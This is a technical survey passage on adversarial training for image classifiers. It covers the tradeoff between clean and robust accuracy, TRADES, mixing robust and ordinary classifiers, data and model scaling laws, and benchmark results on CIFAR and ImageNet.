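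Pan's study of weight drift offers a way to recover from a collapse. The method uses two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked logits, and after every epoch the trainer measures validation accuracy under ten-step PGD. If accuracy is more than eight points below the best so far, the trainer replaces the current weights with their running average. Healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points, and every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. The result can depend heavily on the threshold. On one seed, a run with the eight-point threshold reached 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a ten-point threshold, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

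With the guard, the method averaged 50.45% on CIFAR-10, matching PGD with weight averaging in about half the training time. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.15%, against 26.90% for PGD with weight averaging. Two of the four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the guard, and none collapsed with it. Because there were only four runs, Pan calculates that the true rate of collapse with the guard could still be as high as 53%. The guard cannot prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights.

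## Deciding how much clean accuracy to give up

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and requires more computation. RobustBench lists an ordinary WRN-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly eight points more than the slightly larger, adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Someone who expects few attacks may prefer the ordinary network even though it is not robust.

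### Measuring the loss

Papers on robust training usually report their networks' clean and robust accuracy, but seldom the clean accuracy the same networks would have reached with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* provides that figure for the 186 robust networks on RobustBench. It calculates the gap by subtracting an ordinary network's clean accuracy from the robust network's, so a negative gap means the robust network is less accurate on clean data. The table gives mean accuracies and gaps, in percentage points, relative to both the best ordinary network known for the dataset and an ordinary network with the same architecture.

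| Dataset and budget | Clean | Robust, AutoAttack | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to same architecture | Same architecture, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

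(Some of the benchmark's figure captions disagree with its tables. One puts the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 network at 64%, well below the mean given here.)

Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary one overstates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, because the ordinary network often has a stronger architecture too. Matching architectures gives a better measure, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. Niklas Bunzel, who built the benchmark, found no published ordinary accuracy for those exact architectures and used related ones as proxies. The proxy for WRN-70-16 is the much smaller WRN-40-8, which reaches 95.34% on CIFAR-10. If WRN-70-16 would do better than that with ordinary training, the proxy makes the accuracy loss look too small. With this proxy, one robust WRN-70-16 in the ℓ2 group appears 0.17 points more accurate than its ordinary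 counterpart.

On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the gap is smaller among exact matches. But there are only ten of them, and they may happen to be networks that lost less accuracy. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact.

Even when the robust and ordinary networks have the same architecture, the measured loss of clean accuracy depends on how the ordinary one was trained. *VanillaBench* lists WRN-28-10 at 96.0% on CIFAR-10, the figure from the original paper on that architecture. RobustBench's ordinary WRN-28-10 scores 1.2 points lower. For common ImageNet architectures, *VanillaBench* uses the original published weights rather than newer ones from improved training recipes, so the loss on ImageNet may be larger than the table shows.

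Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attacker perturbs a share q of the inputs, an ordinary network gets all of these wrong, and every error costs the same. A robust network that gives up c points of clean accuracy and has robust accuracy r makes fewer errors overall if

q > c / (c + r).

At the mean gaps between robust and ordinary networks of the same architecture, the two break even when attacks make up 12% of inputs on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 15% on ImageNet and 35% on CIFAR-100. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, breaks even with an ordinary network of 96% clean accuracy when attacks make up about 3% of inputs.

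### A problem where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can have both clean and adversarial accuracy near 100%. It has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, one reliable input, and d weak inputs. The reliable input equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak input is an independent normal variable with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

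With p = 0.9, d = 100 and η = 0.2, a single weak input has the correct sign only 58% of the time. The average of all 100 has a mean of 0.2 in the correct direction and a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. Its mean is therefore two standard deviations from zero, and its sign is correct 97.7% of the time. As a result, a classifier trained only for clean accuracy will rely heavily on the weak inputs.

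An attacker who can change every input by up to 0.4 can shift all the weak inputs towards the wrong class. This moves their average from +0.2 to −0.2, and the average then has the correct sign only 2.3% of the time. The same attacker can move the reliable input from 1 to 0.6, which does not change its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak inputs | 97.7% | 2.3% |
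| Reliable input alone | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Best possible use of all inputs on clean data | 98.8% | 6.7% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

if the budget is at least 2η. Here that is 9δ, so a clean accuracy of 95% limits robust accuracy to 45%, and 98% limits it to 18%.

The limit arises because the attack gives the weak inputs the distribution of the wrong class. An attacked example whose reliable input is correct then looks exactly like a clean example of the other class whose reliable input is wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it can get only one of them right. The attacked kind makes up 90% of attacked examples, while the clean kind makes up only 10% of clean ones. Each percentage point of clean accuracy gained by getting the rare clean cases right therefore lowers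 robust accuracy by nine points.

More data cannot remove this limit, because it comes from the distribution itself. The limit applies only when the reliable input is sometimes wrong and the perturbation budget is large enough to reverse the weak inputs. With a budget of 0.05, the average of the weak inputs keeps a mean of 0.15 and is correct 93.3% of the time, so a robust classifier would still use it.

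Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data. On MNIST, a linear classifier with ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one ignored pixels whose correlation was below some threshold. When they trained networks on subsets of different sizes, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy if there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grew, the robust networks became less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones. This fits the idea that ordinary networks learn to use fragile features once they have enough data to find them, though it doesn't prove that those features are indispensable.

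### Arguments that the loss is avoidable

In that model the two classes overlap, so some examples of different classes are arbitrarily close together. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that photographs are different, because images of different classes in the standard datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust at the usual budgets. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can give each input the class of the nearest image. An image changed by less than r is then less than r from the original and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every image of another class, so its label stays the same. The paper proves that separated data also allow an accurate and robust classifier whose output changes only at a limited rate.

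This proves that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. The nearest-image rule above requires the labels of all the images, including those in the test set. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) addresses this point with its "No Free Robustness" theorem, which concerns problems that have a perfectly robust classifier and are easy to learn when there is no attacker.

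Robust learning can fail even when both are true. Let each input contain 20 large values, each +1 or −1, and one tiny value. The sign of the tiny value gives the label, and so does some arbitrary rule on the 20 large values. Ordinary training only needs to find the sign of the tiny value. If the perturbation budget is large enough to erase that value, a robust classifier needs the rule, which can assign either label to each of 2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000 combinations. A training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 5% of these, so the classifier has to guess the rest. Real images are more regular, so robust learning may need far less data, but separation alone does not guarantee that.

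*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* uses human vision as evidence that vision can be both accurate and robust. But Tsipras and colleagues argue that people are less accurate than trained networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a robust network might match human accuracy and still be less accurate than an ordinary network.

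Nakkiran blames the simplicity of the classifier in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019). For one particular problem, he showed that every linear classifier satisfies

(robust error) + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1 for some γ > 0,

so as clean error approaches zero, robust error approaches 100%. He proposed that a more complex classifier could avoid the conflict. A variation on the earlier model shows how. Replace the reliable input with two inputs, u and v, each +1 or −1 at random but with a product that always equals y. Neither tells a linear classifier anything about the class, so the only useful evidence left for it is the 100 weak inputs, which an attacker can reverse. A classifier that multiplies u by v is always correct, and a change of 0.4 does not alter the sign of the product.

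Nakkiran's explanation is consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' theorem. That theorem covers every classifier, although *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes it as a result about linear classifiers. A more complex classifier helps only when the data contain a robust rule that a simple classifier cannot express.

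In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan and colleagues consider a shortage of data as a source of the tradeoff. Training a model to give consistent predictions around a few training points also changes its predictions elsewhere, where there are no labels to correct them. In their remedy, robust self-training, an ordinary model assigns labels to unlabelled inputs, and the robust model learns to match those labels while resisting perturbations. For linear regression, they prove that this achieves the lowest possible robust error without raising clean error above that of the ordinary model. In their experiments, it reduced both errors compared with plain adversarial training at every sample size.

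One study found that adversarial training harmed clean accuracy most when labelled data were scarce, but Tsipras and colleagues saw the harm appear as the amount of data grew. A proof for linear regression does not settle which pattern applies to deep networks. If a shortage of data were the whole explanation, though, adding training images should have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training in Tsipras and colleagues' experiments.

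### How far a robust boundary has to move

Morris and colleagues measure the loss geometrically. They compare two classifiers for a two-class problem: the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, and the classifier with the lowest possible error under attack. Their measure is the Hausdorff distance between the regions that these classifiers assign to the same class, which is the furthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, they prove that this distance is at most

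C₀ · √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and
C₁ · ε if it is smooth,

where ε is the perturbation budget and the constants depend on the data, the norm and the number of inputs.

Suppose two classes in one dimension are normally distributed with variance 1, class 0 with mean −1 and class 1 with mean +1, and class 0 is three times as common. The Bayes classifier switches from class 0 to class 1 at 0.549. For perturbations of up to 0.1, the most robust classifier switches at 0.610, and clean accuracy falls from 87.30% to 87.27%. The loss is tiny because both classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary, so relabeling the points between the two thresholds adds little net error. When the boundary is smooth, the extra clean error grows roughly with the square of the distance it moves.

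The theorem assumes that the trainer can choose any classifier and finds the exact optimum, and that the difference between the class densities grows steadily with distance from the Bayes boundary. The version for finite training sets requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the number of inputs and C lies between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, even C = 1.5 gives a number with more than 6,900 digits. So for small perturbation budgets, the min-max objective doesn't inherently force a conflict between clean accuracy and robustness, but the theorem gives little reason to expect that a network trained on 50,000 images will avoid one.

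### Setting the balance with TRADES

A trainer still has to choose a compromise for the network at hand. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced, starts by splitting the robust error in two:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change can push them across. The two add up to the network's error under attack. For the original TRADES network on RobustBench, that total is 46.92%, with 15.08% natural error and 31.84% boundary error. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, it is 55.96%, with 12.86% natural error and 43.10% boundary error. The TRADES network has about two points more natural error and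 eleven points less boundary error.

Minimizing natural error can maximize robust error. Zhang and colleagues divide the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has 50% natural error and 50% robust error.

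Neither error has a useful gradient, since each image counts as either 0 or 1. TRADES replaces them with smooth upper bounds. For two classes, let f(x) be a score whose sign gives the prediction, and let

φ(a) = log₂(1 + exp(−a)).

This function is 1 at a = 0, greater than 1 for negative a, and close to zero for large positive a. The derivation has two steps.

1. If the network gets a clean image wrong, f(x)·y is zero or negative, so φ(f(x)·y) is at least 1. The average of this term is therefore at least the natural error.
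2. If an allowed change x′ crosses the boundary, f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs (or one of them is zero). Their product is zero or negative, so φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 for any positive λ. The average of its largest value within the budget is at least the boundary error.

Adding the two gives the training objective:

min_f E[ φ(f(x)·y) + max_(x′) φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ].

Zhang and colleagues prove a finer version of this bound and show that no bound of its kind is tighter across all possible distributions. This result concerns the worst-case distribution, so the bound may not be tight for photographs.

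The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ is very large, the second term is nearly constant, so training only reduces natural error and, in the striped example, leads to the classifier that follows the stripes. If λ is close to zero, any crossing is penalized so heavily that the safest solution is to give every input the same label.

With several classes, the usual form of the loss uses cross-entropy and the KL divergence, with a weight β in the role of 1/λ:

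−log p_y(x) + β · max_δ KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

Suppose two networks classify the same image into one of two classes. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack. The second gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both networks classify the image correctly with and without the attack, and they are equally confident under attack.

| Network | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Loss, β = 1 | Loss, β = 6 |
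|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 clean, 0.6 attacked | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| 0.7 clean, 0.6 attacked | 0.357 | 0.022 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The first network has the lower loss when β = 1, and the second does when β = 6. A large β makes the network less confident on clean images so that its answers change less under attack, and the network misclassifies some clean images. The term that β multiplies contains no label, so a trainer can also apply it to unlabelled images.

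Published results give a rough idea of how much these choices can change a small network's accuracy. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using TRADES with β = 1 and measured 87.88% clean accuracy and 40.32% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, also trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES, presumably with the more usual larger β, and measured 79.67% and 47.62%. Other differences between the two recipes also contribute to the gap. In *Generalist++*, averaging the clean and attacked losses instead of training only on attacked images had a similar effect, raising clean accuracy from 84.32% to 87.34% and lowering robust accuracy from 44.37% to 40.06%.

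### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

TRADES fixes the balance between clean accuracy and robustness during training. A user can also train a robust network and an ordinary one separately and combine their answers afterwards. The simplest way is to average their class probabilities, using the same weight for every input. The user can change this weight without retraining either network.

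This works only if the robust network has suitable confidence levels. Suppose there are two classes, the robust network has a weight of 0.6, and the ordinary network is always certain: right on clean images and wrong on attacked ones. On an attacked image, only the robust network supports the correct class, so the mixture is right if

0.6 × (its confidence) > 0.5,

that is, if the robust network is more than 83% confident. On a clean image that the robust network gets wrong, the ordinary network can correct it as long as the robust network is less than 83% confident in its mistake. The robust network should therefore be very confident when it is right, even under attack, and unsure when it is wrong.

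*MixedNUTS* (2024) adjusts a network's confidence without further training by applying a nonlinear transformation to its logits, with three parameters chosen by grid search. The transformation hardly affects the network's accuracy, so the mixture's improvement comes from the changed confidence. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the mixture reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy under an attack adapted to it. The best single network on RobustBench trained with the same number of synthetic images, a RaWideResNet-70-16, has 93.27% and 71.07%. The mixture therefore makes over a quarter fewer errors on clean images than this network, but its robust accuracy is 1.4 points lower.

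Another mixture on RobustBench, called adaptive smoothing, trains an extra network to choose the mixing weight. It has 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy. (*VanillaBench* attributes the smallest gap to the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, 4.27 points, to *MixedNUTS*, but that figure matches adaptive smoothing.)

The trade-off is more favourable on CIFAR-100, where *MixedNUTS* reports 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-100 entry in *VanillaBench* is a MeanSparse network with 75.13% clean and 44.78% robust accuracy. Compared with that network, the mixture gains about eight percentage points of clean accuracy and loses about three of robust accuracy, or fewer if gradient masking inflates MeanSparse's robust accuracy as it did on CIFAR-10.

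Part of the gain comes from extra data, because the ordinary networks in these mixtures were pretrained on large additional datasets. The CIFAR-10 mixture also has 499.5 million parameters in total, and the user has to run both networks on every image. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem applies to mixtures as well as single networks, so mixing does not remove the limit in their model.

### Testing claims of a better trade-off

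A new method may just trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy, as changing β would. It moves the frontier, the set of best available compromises, only if it raises one accuracy without lowering the other, compared with the best existing networks of similar size trained on similar data.

*Generalist++* trains two copies of a network side by side, one on clean images and one on attacked images. A third set of weights, θ_g, follows a running average of the two:

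θ_g ← 0.999·θ_g + 0.001·( γ·θ_attacked + (1 − γ)·θ_clean ).

After epoch 75 of 120, the trainer periodically copies θ_g back into both networks, which keeps them close enough for their average to work. The finished network uses θ_g and is no larger than an ordinary one. Each network can have its own learning rate and weight decay during training, which is an advantage over combining both losses in one objective.

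*Robust Alignment* starts from an experiment on boundary samples, which are training images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Reducing the perturbation on these images affected clean accuracy but hardly changed robust accuracy. Reducing it on the other images greatly lowered robust accuracy. The resulting method, RAAT, therefore uses weaker attacks on boundary samples. It also adds a consistency penalty. The trainer makes two altered versions of an image, such as different crops, attacks both and blends the results. The penalty encourages the network's prediction for this blend to match the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions.

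Both papers report higher clean and robust accuracy than plain adversarial training, but their baselines are weak. The table adds stronger recipes for plain PGD training from experiments by Pang and colleagues and by Pan and Yao, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with ResNet-18-type networks.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD, baseline in *Generalist++* | 84.32% | 44.37% |
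| Generalist, clean and ℓ∞ | 89.09% | 46.07% |
| Plain PGD, baseline in *Robust Alignment* | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| RAAT added to ReBAT | 82.76% | 51.65% |
| PGD, Pang and colleagues' default recipe | 82.5% | 48.5% |
| PGD stopped soon after it fools the network, Pang and colleagues | 86.5% | 46.6% |
| PGD with weight averaging, Pan and Yao | 82.36% | 50.49% |

The basic version of RAAT does not improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Its results lie almost exactly on a straight line between those of Pang and colleagues' two recipes, which differ only in when the attack stops. It beats Cons-AT, an earlier consistency method and the strongest baseline in the paper, by at most 0.3 points on either measure, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

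A second version, RAAT++, uses a loss based on MART. It is more accurate than RAAT under ten-step PGD (54.87% against 54.55%) but less accurate on clean images and under AutoAttack. The paper's summary of improvements uses the better version's result for each measure, so no single network achieves all the gains it lists.

The version built on ReBAT, an earlier method that includes weight averaging, provides better evidence. Compared with ReBAT, it gains 0.67 points of clean accuracy and 0.93 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 0.79 and 0.48 points on CIFAR-100. It also beats Pan and Yao's weight-averaged PGD on both measures. This looks like a real but small improvement in the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

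Wang, Ye and colleagues also rank methods by the mean of clean and robust accuracy, which can favour a method that gives up too much robustness for clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary PreActResNet-18 with 72.92% clean accuracy and no robustness would score 36.5, only 1.5 points below GAIRAT, one of the defences they compare. Their second summary measure, the harmonic mean, would be zero for this network.

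Generalist has a stronger case at the high-accuracy end. Its ResNet-18 has 2.6 points more clean accuracy than the PGD recipe with early-stopped attacks and only half a point less robust accuracy, though this comparison somewhat favours Generalist because only Generalist uses weight averaging. The result is clearer for a larger network. A WRN-32-10 trained with Generalist reaches 91.03% clean and 52.91% robust accuracy, while Pang and colleagues' best plain PGD run on the similar WRN-34-10 reached 86.42% and 53.01%. The closest RobustBench entry of that size trained without extra data has 88.22% and 52.86%. If Generalist's figures are right, it adds about three points of clean accuracy over that entry at the same robustness. However, the figures come from its inventors' own tests, and the April 2026 copy of RobustBench has no entry for the network.

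The gain is smaller on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50 at 4/255, Generalist raised clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and robust accuracy from 34.96% to 35.88%. Wang, Mo and colleagues tested 5,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

Extra training images can improve the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy much more than either method has. RobustBench lists a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images at 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy, which is 1.4 and 14.4 points higher than the larger Generalist network.

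## Adding data, model size and compute

Extra images help adversarial training far more than they usually help ordinary training. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues gave a theoretical reason in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), showing that a problem can be learnable from one example but need many more to be learned robustly. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke proved a related result about the number of model parameters.

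### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt and colleagues studied two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, with d inputs. An example of class y is y·θ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every input, where θ is an unknown vector of length √d. If σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), one example is enough to learn a linear classifier with 99% clean accuracy. With noise of that order and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, however, any learning method needs at least on the order of

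ε² · √d / log d

examples to do noticeably better than guessing. For moderate budgets, simple averaging succeeds with about ε²·√d examples, so the bound is nearly tight.

Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and each entry of θ is +1 or −1. The learner averages y·x over its examples to get an estimate w of θ, then classifies by the sign of w·x. With one example, each entry of w is typically off by 5. These errors mostly cancel in the sum over 10,000 entries, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%.

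The errors in w don't cancel under attack. An attacker with ε = 0.5 shifts the score by 0.5 · Σ|w_i|, and errors of either sign tend to increase that sum. The shift is about 20,300, against an average score of 10,000, so robust accuracy is close to zero. With ten examples, the typical error in w falls to 1.6 and the shift to about 7,500, which raises robust accuracy to about 99.6%.

The result depends on how the data are distributed. Schmidt and colleagues also considered inputs that are always +1 or −1. A classifier can round these inputs to the nearer of the two values, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits resemble this case more than photographs do.

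### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem concerns the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input moves. A model with a small constant cannot change its output much under a small perturbation. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they prove that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy labels in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

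√(n·d / p).

Fitting the labels may take only about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n·d. The argument has three steps.

1. On high-dimensional data, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average almost everywhere.
2. The chance that it matches n noisy labels by luck is therefore roughly exp(−n·d/L²).
3. A family of models with p parameters behaves like about exp(p) different functions, so it probably contains a match only if p is at least n·d/L².

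The first step assumes isoperimetry, meaning that every smooth function of the data concentrates in this way, as it does for Gaussian data. The theorem also assumes that the labels contain noise, that the model fits them with error below the noise level, and that the weights are not extremely large.

CIFAR-10's training set has n·d = 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A WRN-28-10 has 36 million parameters and a WRN-70-16 has 267 million. The comparison is rough, because photographs probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. The theorem also has little bearing on a network trained on hundreds of millions of images about once each, since training this way gives it little opportunity to memorise their labels.

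### Where the gains on CIFAR-10 came from

Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 web images that resembled CIFAR-10, then trained a robust network on those images and CIFAR-10 together. RobustBench lists the resulting WRN-28-10 at 59.53% robust accuracy, 6.5 points higher than the original TRADES network, which is slightly larger.

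Images generated by diffusion models, which are networks that turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, later replaced the web images. A trainer can fit a diffusion model to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and then generate as many labelled images as needed, without collecting new photographs. The leaderboard's entries for the WRN-70-16 architecture show the effect at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

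| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, best known |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| With extra real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| With 1 million synthetic images | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| With 100 million synthetic images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| With 50 million synthetic images from a better diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Image quality seems to matter more than quantity, although the recipes also differ in other ways. Using a hundred times as many images added two points, and switching to half that many better images added another 4.6.

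Larger networks also help. With the same 100 million synthetic images, a ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.38%, and a WRN-70-16 reached 66.10%. A redesigned WRN-70-16 gained only 0.4 points over the standard one in the last row.

A WideResNet-94-16 with 73.71% robust accuracy led the April 2026 copy of the model list that Croce and colleagues maintain, and it was still first in May.

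### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) produced the leading network while studying how robustness grows with scale. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from seven versions of three generators. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images. FID ranged from 35.54 to 1.65, with lower values indicating better images. Each network saw nearly every image only once, so more training always meant more new data.

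Their main formula predicts the TRADES loss on test images from the number of parameters N, the number of training images D, and the FID:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E,

where B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) and E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. Neither reduces E. A straight line fitted to their results converts the loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

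robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

The record network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, drawn from a pool of 300 million different synthetic images and the CIFAR-10 training set. At an FID of 1.65, the formula's three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which converts to a predicted accuracy of 73.6%. The measured accuracy is 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually gives a figure about a point lower than this PGD attack, so the formula slightly underestimates the network's accuracy.

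Training a network of size N on an amount of data D takes about 7,822·N·D floating-point operations (FLOPs). The constant is large partly because an update with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss takes as much compute as 27 forward passes, nine times as much as an ordinary update. With good images, N and D should grow at about the same rate, each roughly in proportion to the square root of the compute. With the worst images, more of the extra compute should go into enlarging the network.

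Earlier record holders used networks too large for their datasets. A WideResNet-82-8 trained with the same compute as the previous record holder, a WRN-70-16, reached 71.59%, almost a point more, at less than a third of the size. Another network, trained on synthetic images alone, reached 71.7%. A smaller network also takes less compute to run, and training one half the optimal size to the same loss takes only about 10% more compute.

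Further gains require much more compute. The record run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. By the formula, ten times as much compute with equally good images would add about 2.4 points, and a thousand times as much would add about 5.6. Unlimited compute would reach 84%, because E would still be 0.561. With perfect synthetic images, E falls to 0.48 and the limit rises to about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching this higher limit would take 10³⁰ FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

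These limits are extrapolated from networks that never got much beyond 74%. A second formula, fitted to all seven image qualities, has an E of 0.52 for perfect images, which the same conversion turns into a ceiling of 87%. Both formulas describe WideResNets trained with one recipe, so a better architecture or training method could have a different limit.

### When the attack changes what the picture shows

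Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether the predicted ceiling came from the images themselves. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions, rating their confidence in each label as high or low, and later labelled the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

If people would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. The 727 images that met neither condition were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers and the network gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

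The study had only three participants, all of whom knew the project. The average of 90.46% implies that they classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals, so they must have misread at least a tenth of the originals too, and some of the 727 were probably unclear before the attack. Still, the large drop means that changes of 8/255 can hide or replace the object in a CIFAR-10 image, as the much larger MNIST budgets did in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment. An attack can fool a weak network without affecting what a person sees, but to fool a strong one it has to alter the features that people use too.

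This makes 100% robust accuracy a doubtful goal at this budget. To reach it, a network would have to keep answering "horse" for a picture that people now see as a dog. A classifier could do that in principle, for example by looking up the nearest original image, but it would be wrong about what the picture shows. The 727 invalid images are 7.3% of the test set, so gains beyond roughly 93% might not be improvements. The exact threshold is uncertain because the attack depends on the network, and another network's attacked images could be invalid more or less often.

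Current networks still have plenty of room to improve. Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving the invalid images out of the test, which raises their network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%, a gap of about 17 points. The reduced test would be unfair for comparing networks, though, because it leaves out only images that their network got wrong.

### Vision transformers and the current records

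A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into small patches and combines information from all of them, whereas a convolutional network such as a WideResNet combines neighbouring pixels first. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a CIFAR-10 result above the leaderboard's best. Their ViT-L/2, with 302 million parameters, has 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 (one of their tables prints 74.94%). They ran the test themselves, and the April 2026 leaderboard does not list the network.

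Much of the gain seems to come from the transformer architecture. Trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million synthetic images, the ViT-L/2 reached 72.17%, against 70.69% for a WRN-70-16 trained for as many epochs with as many images. A smaller ViT-B/2 with 85 million parameters reached 71.31%. Wu and colleagues used a different optimiser, Lion, but it improved a WRN-28-10 by only 0.1 points. Training the ViT-L/2 five times as long, for 10,000 epochs, added the other 2.8 points. By then it had processed 500 million images, as many as the WideResNet-94-16, though from a smaller and slightly worse set. The scaling formula predicts about 73% for a WideResNet of that size, so the formula's limits don't necessarily apply to transformers.

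Transformers depend heavily on the extra images. In a shorter run, a ViT-B/2 trained only on real CIFAR-10 images had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. The same model trained only on synthetic images had 94.41% and 73.56%. The best mixture, nine synthetic images for every real one, raised robust accuracy by only another 0.2 points. Wu and colleagues kept the last checkpoint rather than using early stopping, so robust overfitting does not seem to have been a serious problem with this much data.

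On CIFAR-100, their ViT-L/2 has 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy. The best entry on RobustBench, a WRN-70-16, has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. The MeanSparse version of that network drops to 42.25% robust accuracy when the attack handles its gradients properly.

MeanSparse also makes the ImageNet record at 4/255 uncertain. *VanillaBench* reports 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy for a MeanSparse Swin-L, a transformer that processes the image in local windows. The operator's apparent gains disappeared on both CIFAR datasets, so the robust accuracy here may be too high as well. When MeanSparse appeared, the best network without it had 59.56% robust accuracy.

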